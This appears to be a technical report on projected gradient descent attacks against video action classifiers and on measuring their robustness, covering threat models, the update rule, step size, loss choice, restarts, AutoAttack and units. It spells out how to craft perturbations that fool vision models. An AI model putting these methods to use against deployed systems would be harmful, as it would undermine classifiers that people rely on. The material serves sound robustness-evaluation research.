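# Projected gradient descent attacks on video models and the measurement of their robustness

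## Adversarial examples, projected gradient descent and video classifiers

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. It came into use on photo classifiers, and researchers now also apply it to video models: classifiers that name the action in a recording, detectors that mark where objects are, and segmenters that assign each pixel to an object or the background. Most of this work aims to measure robustness, meaning how well a model performs when someone deliberately alters its input, which ordinary test scores do not show. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, but a search aimed at failures may find one.

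### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on such examples in deep networks, left unexplained why networks that do well on new images fail on others that look just like them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

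Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, an attacker who shifts every input value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by εmn. This total grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the sum rises by about 5.9. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

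A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, and so determines what counts as a successful attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two possible goals for an attack on a classifier C, where x′ is an altered version of an input with true label y. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The untargeted goal is easier to reach, but some of the resulting errors are uninteresting. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier may only mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

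A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and may have only a limited number of queries. Most evaluations grant white-box access because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues add the security engineering principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret. They also note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

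The permitted changes need a limit, since an attacker who could replace the whole picture could always change its label. The usual limit is a budget ε on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation δ, which the attacker adds to the pixel values. This norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change every pixel in the image by that much. Real attackers are not bound by this limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a test with a precise meaning, and they think that a model which fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that passes may still fail under those conditions.

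A robustness score measures something different if the attacker's goal or permitted changes are different. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

### PGD on a single image

A white-box attacker with an L-infinity budget tries to find the perturbation δ within that budget that maximises the model's loss. The loss is normally the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the true label y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Backpropagation, which is used to compute gradients in training, also gives the gradient of this loss with respect to each pixel value, and so the direction in which to change that value to increase the loss.

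Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, a method they named the fast gradient sign method. The sign is enough because the limit applies to each value separately. If the loss were linear, the best perturbation would push every value to its limit in the helpful direction, whether its gradient was large or tiny. But the loss is only roughly linear near the starting image, and over a longer distance the signs change. PGD therefore takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh before each one. Its present form goes back to work by Madry and colleagues in 2017, as Kinfu and Vidal (2022) recount in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*. For a model f, an image x and a true label y, the update is

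$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_i),\, y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns δ to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L-infinity limit, the projection sets any entry of δ above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. The attacker makes M updates, starting from δ = 0 in the simplest version. The attacker also clips the values of x + δ to the range 0 to 255 so that it remains a valid image. The updates aim to increase the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with y\* and steps against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen wrong label.

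The table gives an example of each operation over two steps on an invented image of three grey pixels, with values on the 0–255 scale. The budget is ε = 4/255 and the step size is α = 3/255.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 3 | 250 |
| Permitted range | 116 to 124 | 0 to 7 | 246 to 254 |
| Gradient at the original image | 0.020 | −0.500 | 0.001 |
| Value after step 1 | 123 | 0 | 253 |
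| Gradient at the new image | 0.040 | −0.300 | −0.002 |
| Step 2, before projection | 126 | −3 | 250 |
| Step 2, after projection and clipping | 124 | 0 | 250 |
| Perturbation δ | +4 | −3 | 0 |

In the first step, all three pixels move by 3, although the gradient at pixel 2 is 500 times the gradient at pixel 3. No value leaves its allowed range. The second step takes pixel 1 to 126, and the projection brings it back to 124, the edge of the budget. The same step would take pixel 2 to −3. The budget allows −1, but pixel values can't be negative, so pixel 2 stays at 0. The gradient at pixel 3 has changed sign, so the second step returns that pixel to its starting value.

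Kurakin and colleagues tested such an iterative attack on Inception v3, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They changed each pixel value by 1 per step and took 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. The single-step method halved accuracy even at the smallest values of ε, and the iterative method lowered it further when ε was below 48. They limited their later experiments to ε ≤ 16, where viewers see the change as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

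PGD does not guarantee an error. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that it needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at ε = 4/255 with a step size of ε/4. Against models trained to resist attack, PGD took thousands of steps on some images and never succeeded on many others. When it failed, it had often fallen into a cycle. Pixel 3 in the table suggests how a cycle starts, since a value can alternate between 250 and 253 for as long as its gradient keeps changing sign. Once the whole perturbation returns to an earlier state, the same gradients follow in the same order, so more steps of the same fixed size cannot help.

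### From a recording to a model input

A video file is compressed, so a decoder first converts it into frames, the individual images of the recording. Most classifiers accept a fixed number of frames, fewer than the recording contains, so the software then selects some. In this report, a clip is the sequence of frames that the model receives as one input, and a video is the whole recording. The frames of a clip may be consecutive, or they may be sampled at regular intervals to cover a longer action with few frames. The software also resizes the frames and usually crops them to a fixed height and width.

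A video classifier takes each clip as a tensor, an array of T × H × W × C numbers, for T frames of height H and width W with C colour channels (three for red, green and blue). *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced C3D, an early and widely used video network that takes clips of 16 frames. The software resizes each frame to 128 × 171 pixels and crops it to 112 × 112, which gives 602,112 values per clip. According to the review chapter *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), the more recent ViViT takes clips of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, or about 4.8 million values. Researchers who study attacks commonly assume that the attacker can change these values directly.

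A clip covers only part of a video, so labelling the whole video means combining the predictions for several clips. Tran and colleagues averaged the predictions for ten random clips from each video. "Accuracy" can therefore refer to single clips or to whole videos. On Sports-1M, a collection of sports videos, C3D trained from scratch ranked the correct label first for 44.9% of single clips and 60.0% of videos.

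### How video classifiers combine frames

*Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014) describes one design for a video classifier, which adds a memory to a network built for still images. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, turns each frame into a vector independently of the other frames. A recurrent layer then processes the vectors in order. At each frame, it computes a new internal state from the current vector and the previous state, and learned gates control how much of the previous state is kept. The layer outputs label probabilities at every frame, and the model averages them to label the clip. Changing one frame can therefore alter the outputs at that frame and all later ones, but not at earlier ones.

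A 3D convolutional network combines neighbouring frames from its first layer onward, because its filters extend over time as well as height and width. In C3D, each filter covers 3 frames by 3 × 3 pixels. A 2D filter applied to a stack of frames merges them into a single image, whereas a 3D filter produces another stack, so later layers can still use the order of events. C3D also has five pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block. The first leaves the number of frames unchanged, and each of the next four halves it, reducing 16 frames to one. Tran and colleagues tested filters of several temporal lengths on UCF101, a set of action videos. Filters one frame long, which in effect treat the frames separately, did clearly worst.

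Video transformers cut the clip into tokens, small pieces that the network represents as vectors, instead of sliding a window over it. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 frame yields 196 tokens and a clip of T frames yields T × 196 (*Rethinking Video ViTs*, 2022). *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) also describes tokens that span several frames. If every token attends to every other, the first layer can relate the opening frame to the last, but the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. A clip of 32 frames has 6,272 tokens and over 39 million pairs. *ViViT* therefore tests arrangements that need less computation, including one that applies attention within each time position first and then relates the time positions. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video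 Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) applies temporal and spatial attention separately inside each block of layers, which gave the best accuracy of the schemes it compared.

PGD requires only that a classifier be differentiable from the output score back to the pixels, and recurrent, convolutional and transformer classifiers all are. Attacks on video still came years after attacks on photographs. Wei, Zhu and Su knew of no earlier attacks on video when they attacked recurrent models in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018).

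### Datasets and scores

Much of the research uses a few datasets of videos labelled by human action. UCF101 has 13,320 videos in 101 classes, and Kinfu and Vidal used 9,537 of the videos for training and 3,783 for testing. HMDB51 is smaller, with 51 classes and many scenes from films. Kinetics-400 has 400 classes and is large enough for researchers to train a network on it and then adapt that network to the smaller datasets.

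Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test videos that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, or adversarial accuracy, is the share of all test videos that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified clean videos that the model misclassifies after the attack. Some papers instead count any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong. Kinfu and Vidal report that PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended 3D convolutional network, which they had adapted to UCF101, from 92.3% on clean videos to around 2%.

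## Running the attack on a whole clip

PGD uses the same mathematics to attack a clip as it does to attack an image. The attacker replaces the image x with a clip X of T frames and gives the perturbation δ the same shape, so that δ = [δ₁, …, δ_T] contains one pattern per frame. The patterns in this clip-wide perturbation differ between frames, but the attacker computes them together from a single loss. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) extended PGD to video in this way. Its clips had 40 colour frames of 112 × 112 pixels, so each step could change 1,505,280 values.

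### The algorithm

The attacker has a classifier f, a clip X with true label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a maximum number of steps M. An untargeted attack runs as follows:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random, uniformly between −ε and ε, and clip X + δ to the valid pixel range.
2. Run the classifier on all the frames of X + δ. This forward pass gives a predicted label and the loss L(f(X + δ), y), which is one number for the whole clip.
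3. If the predicted label is not y, stop. The attack has succeeded.
4. If δ has already had M updates, stop. The attack has failed.
5. Backpropagate the loss to get its gradient with respect to every pixel value of every frame.
6. Add α to each entry of δ that has a positive gradient, and subtract α from each entry that has a negative one.
7. Project δ back into the budget, entry by entry.
8. Clip X + δ to the valid pixel range and return to the forward pass.

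Checking the label adds almost no computation, because the forward pass already produces a prediction. Yet Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) omits the check, so it runs all M updates even if the first one changes the label.

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong label y\* and reverses the signs in step 6. The stopping rule also changes to require that the model output y\*. If the attacker wants bowling, an archery clip that the model labels as golf still counts as a failure.

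The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which Kurakin and colleagues used on photographs, is the same loop started from the unaltered clip (δ = 0) instead of a random point. *Just One Moment* (2020) gives a version for video, with N steps of size ε/N, but applies it to a single frame. Those steps add up to exactly ε, so no value of δ can leave the budget and the projection is unnecessary. A value reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With ten steps, a single step in the opposite direction leaves it at 0.8ε. PGD normally uses larger steps, so a value can reverse direction and still reach the opposite limit.

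Researchers do not use the two names consistently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe PGD as starting either at the original input or at a random point near it, while Doldo and colleagues start theirs at zero. Readers therefore have to check an attack's settings to find out whether it used a random start.

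### How one loss couples the frames

The projection limits each pixel value separately, so an attacker who moves a pixel in frame 1 by the full ε can still move the pixels in frame 2 by the full ε. But the gradient at each pixel depends on all the frames, because the model computes the loss from them together.

The best change to one frame can depend on what is in another. Suppose a clip has two frames, each with a single grey pixel, and the loss is the squared change in brightness, (x₂ − x₁)². If the pixel values are 100 and 103, the gradient is −6 at the first pixel and +6 at the second, so a sign step darkens frame 1 and brightens frame 2. If the second pixel were 97 instead, the gradient at the first pixel would be +6, and a sign step would brighten frame 1.

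The changes to the frames also reinforce one another. The clean clip has a loss of 9. With ε = 4, an attacker who alters only one frame can raise the loss to 49, a gain of 40. An attacker who alters both can move them to 96 and 107, which raises the loss to 121. That gain of 112 is more than the two separate gains combined.

Real classifiers differ in how strongly they couple the frames. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

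$$\nabla L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

where the logits z are the model's raw scores for each class and the p are the probabilities it derives from them. In a 3D convolutional network or a video transformer, the gradient of each logit at a pixel in frame 1 can depend on the content of every other frame. Suppose instead that a model scores each frame separately and averages the logits. The gradient of a logit at a pixel in frame 1 then depends on frame 1 alone. The probabilities still depend on the whole clip, and they decide which wrong class receives the most weight in the sum. The frames therefore tend to push the average towards the same wrong class. If there are only two classes, even this link disappears from the sign step, since p_y − 1 and the other probability then differ only in sign, and the other frames can change the size of the gradient but not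 its direction.

### Step size and number of steps

Kinfu and Vidal measured how much the strength of clip-wide PGD depends on α and M. They used 3D ResNeXt-101, a deep 3D convolutional network, which they took from training on Kinetics-700, a collection of more than 650,000 videos, and then trained further on UCF101. For a given budget, they ran the attack with many combinations of α and M and plotted the resulting losses as a surface. Only a narrow band of step sizes produced the highest loss. On the 0–255 pixel scale, the best α was about 1 when ε was 4 and about 1.8 when ε was 8. Over budgets from 1 to 12, the best values lay close to the line

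$$\hat{\alpha} \approx 0.2\,(\epsilon + 1)$$

Kinfu and Vidal present this as evidence that PGD needs careful tuning on video, but the line gives step sizes close to those researchers already use on images. It puts the best step at 25% of the budget for ε = 4 and at about 22% for ε = 12. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 image classifiers, with and without momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. A step of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. That step size is also near Kinfu and Vidal's optimum for most of their budgets.

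Once the step size α reaches 2ε, increasing it further doesn't change the loss. Every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε, so an upward step of at least 2ε takes even the lowest possible entry to ε or beyond, and the projection then sets it to ε. A downward step likewise always ends at −ε. The attack therefore tests only −ε and ε for each entry, except where the gradient is zero or the pixel range cuts a change short.

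Steps can also be too small for the attack to use its full budget. If ε is 8/255 and the attacker takes five steps of 1/255 from the clean clip, no value can move by more than 5/255. A random start helps only some of the values. An entry that starts at −8/255 needs sixteen upward steps to reach +8/255, and five steps are enough only for entries that start at +3/255 or higher, which is 5/16 of them on average. Kinfu and Vidal's best step of 1.8/255 reaches the edge from the clean clip in five steps and crosses the whole range in nine. At a minimum, α × M should exceed ε for a start at zero and 2ε for a random start.

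An attack may have enough steps to cross the budget but too few to find an error, and a graph of the loss is not enough to tell whether more steps are needed. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on a small network that classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of clothing. The attack used 20 steps of ε/4 from a random start. The loss levelled off before the last step, and Durgule took this as a sign that 20 steps were sufficient. But when Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum on images for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, the loss tended to level off below the value that a better search reached.

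Durgule argues that average loss curves are weak evidence of robustness, because two adversarially trained networks had similar curves but kept 8% and 68% accuracy under attack. However, those accuracies were measured at a budget of 0.2 of the pixel range, and the curves at 0.1. At 0.1, the networks kept 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy, so they were about equally robust and similar curves are to be expected. The step at which each input first changes label is more useful for choosing M. For the network without adversarial training, most failures came at the first update. If many inputs fail only near the end of a run, a longer run will probably make more inputs fail.

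### The videos that survive

Even undefended video classifiers still make a few correct predictions under PGD. The table gives results from Lo and Patel, Kinfu and Vidal, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*. Lo and Patel ran the attack for five steps, and Jiang and colleagues ran it for ten. Clean accuracy is 100% in the last four rows because Jiang and colleagues tested only videos that their models already classified correctly, about 100 per dataset.

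| Study | Undefended model | Dataset | ε (× 1/255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinfu and Vidal | 3D ResNeXt-101 | UCF101 | 4 | 92.3% | 2.65% |
| Kinfu and Vidal | 3D ResNeXt-101 | UCF101 | 8 | 92.3% | 2.38% |
| Kinfu and Vidal | 3D ResNeXt-101 | UCF101 | 12 | 92.3% | 2.11% |
| Kinfu and Vidal | 3D ResNeXt-101 | UCF101 | 15 | 92.3% | 1.89% |
| Lo and Patel | 3D ResNeXt-101 | UCF101 | 4 | 89.0% | 3.3% |
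| Lo and Patel | 3D Wide ResNet-50 | UCF101 | 4 | 88.4% | 11.5% |
| Lo and Patel | 3D ResNeXt-101 | HMDB51 | 4 | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Non-local network | UCF101 | 4 | 100% | 8.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | SlowFast | UCF101 | 4 | 100% | 7.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Non-local network | Kinetics-400 | 4 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | SlowFast | Kinetics-400 | 4 | 100% | 4.0% |

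Kinfu and Vidal's figures are the most puzzling because they barely change with the perturbation budget. Of 3,783 test videos, the model still classifies about 100 correctly at ε = 4 and just over 70 at ε = 15. The larger budget is nearly four times the size and allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Yet the attack fooled the model on only about 30 more videos, even though the smaller budget had already been enough for almost all the others.

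An incomplete search is a likelier explanation for the survivors than a true absence of adversarial examples within 15/255. In a network with no defence, it would be odd for a small group of videos to be far more robust than all the rest. The step size may be unsuitable, since the formula comes from budgets of 1 to 12 and the step of 3.2 at ε = 15 is an extrapolation. PGD may also have cycled on these videos. Or the model may be so confident about them that the cross-entropy gradient is zero. The perturbation would then stay where it started, and a larger budget would make little difference, which fits the nearly constant figures. Lo and Patel's result on HMDB51 is compatible with this last explanation, because the same architecture was much less accurate there, and probably less confident, and PGD left it with no correct predictions. But neither pair of researchers reports the model's confidence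 on the surviving videos.

One way to find out is to attack only the survivors again, with a different loss and new random starts. Another is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attack that can change the pixels freely should drive accuracy to zero, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with it. Lo and Patel ran this check on their defended model, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. An attack that passes can still miss adversarial examples within a small budget, though.

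Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Doldo and colleagues explain that it is generally computationally intractable to prove an image keeps its label under every permitted perturbation, so researchers report how many inputs kept their labels under a particular search. For an undefended model, it matters little whether the true figure is 1.89% or zero, but on a defended model, a search with the same weakness can miss most of the errors.

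### The choice of loss

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, can stop the attack from making progress. When the model gives the true label a probability close to 1, the factors in the gradient (p_y − 1 for the true label and p_i for each other label) are all close to 0, and the computer may round them to exactly 0. The sign of zero is zero, so the update leaves δ unchanged.

If a classifier's logits are 12 for the true class and 9 and 4 for two others, the true class has a probability of about 0.95, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decision on any input, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the probability of the second class falls to about e⁻³⁰⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that these models commonly use, so the whole gradient becomes zero.

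Croce and Hein found this effect in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD had little effect. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, the gradients reappeared and the attack worked. In their main evaluation, an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced the same defence's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. With another loss, it reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

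One alternative is the CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. It becomes positive exactly when the model makes an error. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the CW loss, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 12, 9 and 4, the loss is −3/8, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it.

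On Croce and Hein's 43 image classifiers, the best fixed-step attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the CW loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. A better step size rule lowered these averages by another one or two points, so the choice of loss mattered more. The effect of the loss was uneven across models. Doldo and colleagues found only marginal differences between cross-entropy and DLR on the image models they tested, which suggests that the loss matters mainly for models with unusual gradients. The arithmetic is the same for images and clips, so a confident video classifier can also stall the attack.

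### Restarts and cycles

A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point. The input counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Restarts help because PGD climbs towards a high loss near its starting point, and another start may lead to a higher one. Durgule used three restarts. Croce and Hein compared their evaluation with earlier ones, the most thorough of which used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

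Doldo and colleagues studied when a run can be stopped early. Fixed-step PGD can get stuck in cycles, which form at the edge of the budget. The gradient may point towards a maximum outside the permitted region, and the steps then alternate between two boundary points on either side of the best reachable point. To detect a cycle, their program stores a hash of each perturbation and stops when a hash recurs, which gives the same robust accuracy as running to the end.

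They tested the method on twelve adversarially robust image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. It removed between 1.7% and 96% of the iterations, depending on the model, and about 90% on four of the five ImageNet models. An attacker can use the saved steps for restarts, but on seven CIFAR models this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points, and on two it did not improve the attack. These models come from a public collection of tested defences, which may be why restarts found few additional errors.

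All of this work concerns images. The argument about repeated perturbations also applies to clips if the model is deterministic, but the amount of computation saved may differ. Cycles of length four or more were much more common on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet, so input size seems to affect how PGD cycles, and a clip has many more values than an image from either dataset.

### AutoAttack

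Croce and Hein wanted an evaluation that did not depend on each researcher's choice of step size, loss and starting point. They began with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, so that the attack searches widely at first and then refines the best perturbation it has found. The step size starts at 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole budget. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the perturbation with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checkpoints come after 22, 41 and 57 iterations, and later ones follow at shorter intervals.

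AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one untargeted run.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run against each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean input.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also run against nine classes.
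- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It has 5,000 queries and uses no gradients, so a vanishing gradient cannot stop it.

Each targeted run aims for a particular wrong label, but any wrong label counts as a success. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted attack with five restarts.

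Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic image models from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy measured 89.48%, but the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero, so an evaluation using only cross-entropy would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

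Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD improves on a well-chosen fixed step. On five of the seven CIFAR models they tested, PGD with a step of ε/4 gave a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD, sometimes by more than ten points. Croce and Hein had also tested one of these models, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 89.69%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to 61.74% in their tests, but only to 69.35% when Doldo and colleagues ran it with the same loss. Doldo and colleagues' fixed-step attack reached 62.02%. The large gap on this model therefore seems to come from how they ran Auto-PGD rather than from the method itself. Their other finding is more reliable. On all but one of their ImageNet models, plain PGD came within one percentage point of the robust accuracy from a full ensemble of attacks. Plain PGD can be nearly as good as AutoAttack on a well-behaved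 model, but a researcher with a new defence does not know beforehand whether the model is well-behaved.

AutoAttack has no component designed for video, but it can treat a clip as one large input. Jiang and colleagues included it in their tests of defended video classifiers.

### Computing cost

Each PGD update takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. A test of all 3,783 UCF101 test videos, with 20 steps and five random starts for each video, therefore needs up to

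$$3{,}783 \times 20 \times 5 = 378{,}300$$

forward and backward passes, if each video supplies one clip. Training on the 9,537 UCF101 training videos for about 40 epochs would take as many. Each pass also covers all the frames of a clip, and the backward pass needs intermediate results that the computer normally keeps in memory for every frame.

The total is a maximum, and stopping at the first error can reduce it greatly. An undefended video model might behave like the image classifier that Doldo and colleagues fooled in a median of three steps. If the model still classified 72 videos correctly after all 100 updates and misclassified the rest after three, the test would need about 18,300 updates, less than 5% of the maximum. Stopping early saves much less on robust models, because every video that the attack fails to change to an error gets all 100 updates unless the program detects a cycle.

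AutoAttack requires even more computation. If no attack succeeds on an input, it runs 100 iterations of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 900 with the DLR loss and 900 of FAB, then makes 5,000 queries. If this happened for every UCF101 test video, the total would be about 7.2 million gradient iterations and 18.9 million queries. Croce and Hein themselves used only 1,000 of the ImageNet validation images. Jiang and colleagues say they tested only 100 videos from Kinetics-400 because of the computation required, but the smaller sample makes each percentage less precise. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of video classifiers, records the average processing time per video alongside the success rate, since one attack may beat another only because it ran for longer.

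## The size of the perturbation budget

A budget of 8/255 means the same for a clip as for a photograph, because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest single change. If δ_t is the pattern for frame t, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{t}\,\|\delta_t\|_\infty$$

A clip stays within ε exactly when every frame does, because the largest change in the clip must lie in one of its frames. The budget therefore does not depend on clip length, but a longer clip gives the attacker more values to change. A colour frame of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and a clip of 16 such frames has 602,112. The attacker may change all of them by the full ε.

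A longer clip is not necessarily easier to attack, though. In the linear model described earlier, the attacker can raise the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of values n if the average weight m stays the same. But if a classifier scores 16 frames separately and averages the scores, there are 16 times as many values as in one frame and each has a sixteenth of the weight, so the extra frames don't increase εmn.

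### L2 limits and clip length

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so every frame adds to it:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2^2$$

If all n values change by exactly ε, the L2 norm is ε√n, the most that an L-infinity budget of ε allows. With ε = 8/255 on a 0–1 scale, the maximum is

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{602{,}112} \approx 24.3 \ \text{for the clip} \qquad \tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{37{,}632} \approx 6.1 \ \text{for one frame}$$

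The ratio is √16 = 4. In general, the maximum grows with the square root of the number of frames.

A fixed L2 limit, by contrast, applies to the whole clip, so changing more frames means changing each one less. In a 16-frame clip, a limit of 6.1 lets an attacker change every value in one frame by 8/255 if the other frames are left untouched, or every value in all 16 frames by 2/255. Spread evenly over 64 frames, the change is only 1/255 per value. A researcher comparing clips of different lengths under L2 has to raise the limit in proportion to the square root of the number of frames to keep the same average change per value. The L2 norm also lets an attacker concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels, and a limit of 6.1 is enough to change 37 values from black to white. Wei, Zhu and Su used a related measure, the L2,1 norm, which adds up the L2 norms of the perturbations in each frame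 and favours perturbations that leave most frames untouched.

### Units

Image files usually store pixel values from 0 to 255, and many programs divide these by 255 to get a 0–1 scale. Some classifiers use other ranges, such as the one attacked in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020), whose inputs ran from −1 to 1. Many others take standardised values, where the software subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the difference between the clean and perturbed values, so a change of ε becomes ε/σ.

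The table converts ε = 8/255 and a step of 2/255 to each scale. The last three rows assume standard deviations of 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, measured on the 0–1 scale.

| Scale | Distance from black to white | Budget of 8/255 | Step of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 255 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.0314 | 0.0078 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.0627 | 0.0157 |
| Standardised, red | 4.37 | 0.137 | 0.0342 |
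| Standardised, green | 4.46 | 0.140 | 0.0350 |
| Standardised, blue | 4.44 | 0.139 | 0.0349 |

An attack with the wrong units usually runs without an error message, so the mistake shows up only as a strange accuracy, if at all. Suppose a researcher sets ε to 0.0314, which is 8/255 on the 0–1 scale. If the model takes values from −1 to 1, the budget is only 4/255. If it takes standardised values, the budget is about 1.8/255. If it takes values from 0 to 255, no value can move by more than about 0.03, and the perturbation disappears when the software rounds the pixels to whole numbers. All three mistakes make the model look more robust than it is. Setting ε to 8 on the 0–1 scale makes the model look less robust, because no pixel value can move by more than 1 and the perturbation is therefore unlimited.

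A program can also damage the video by clipping it to the wrong range. On a standardised scale, zero is the channel's mean, so clipping standardised values to the range 0 to 1 replaces every darker-than-average value with the average. The model's accuracy may then fall because of this damage, even if the attack itself was ineffective.

A formula for the step size can also depend on the scale. Kinfu and Vidal's rule, α ≈ 0.2(ε + 1), works only on the 0–255 scale. With ε = 0.0314 on the 0–1 scale, it gives a step of 0.206, more than six times the budget. The 1 in the formula stands for one pixel level, so the correct version for the 0–1 scale is 0.2(ε + 1/255).

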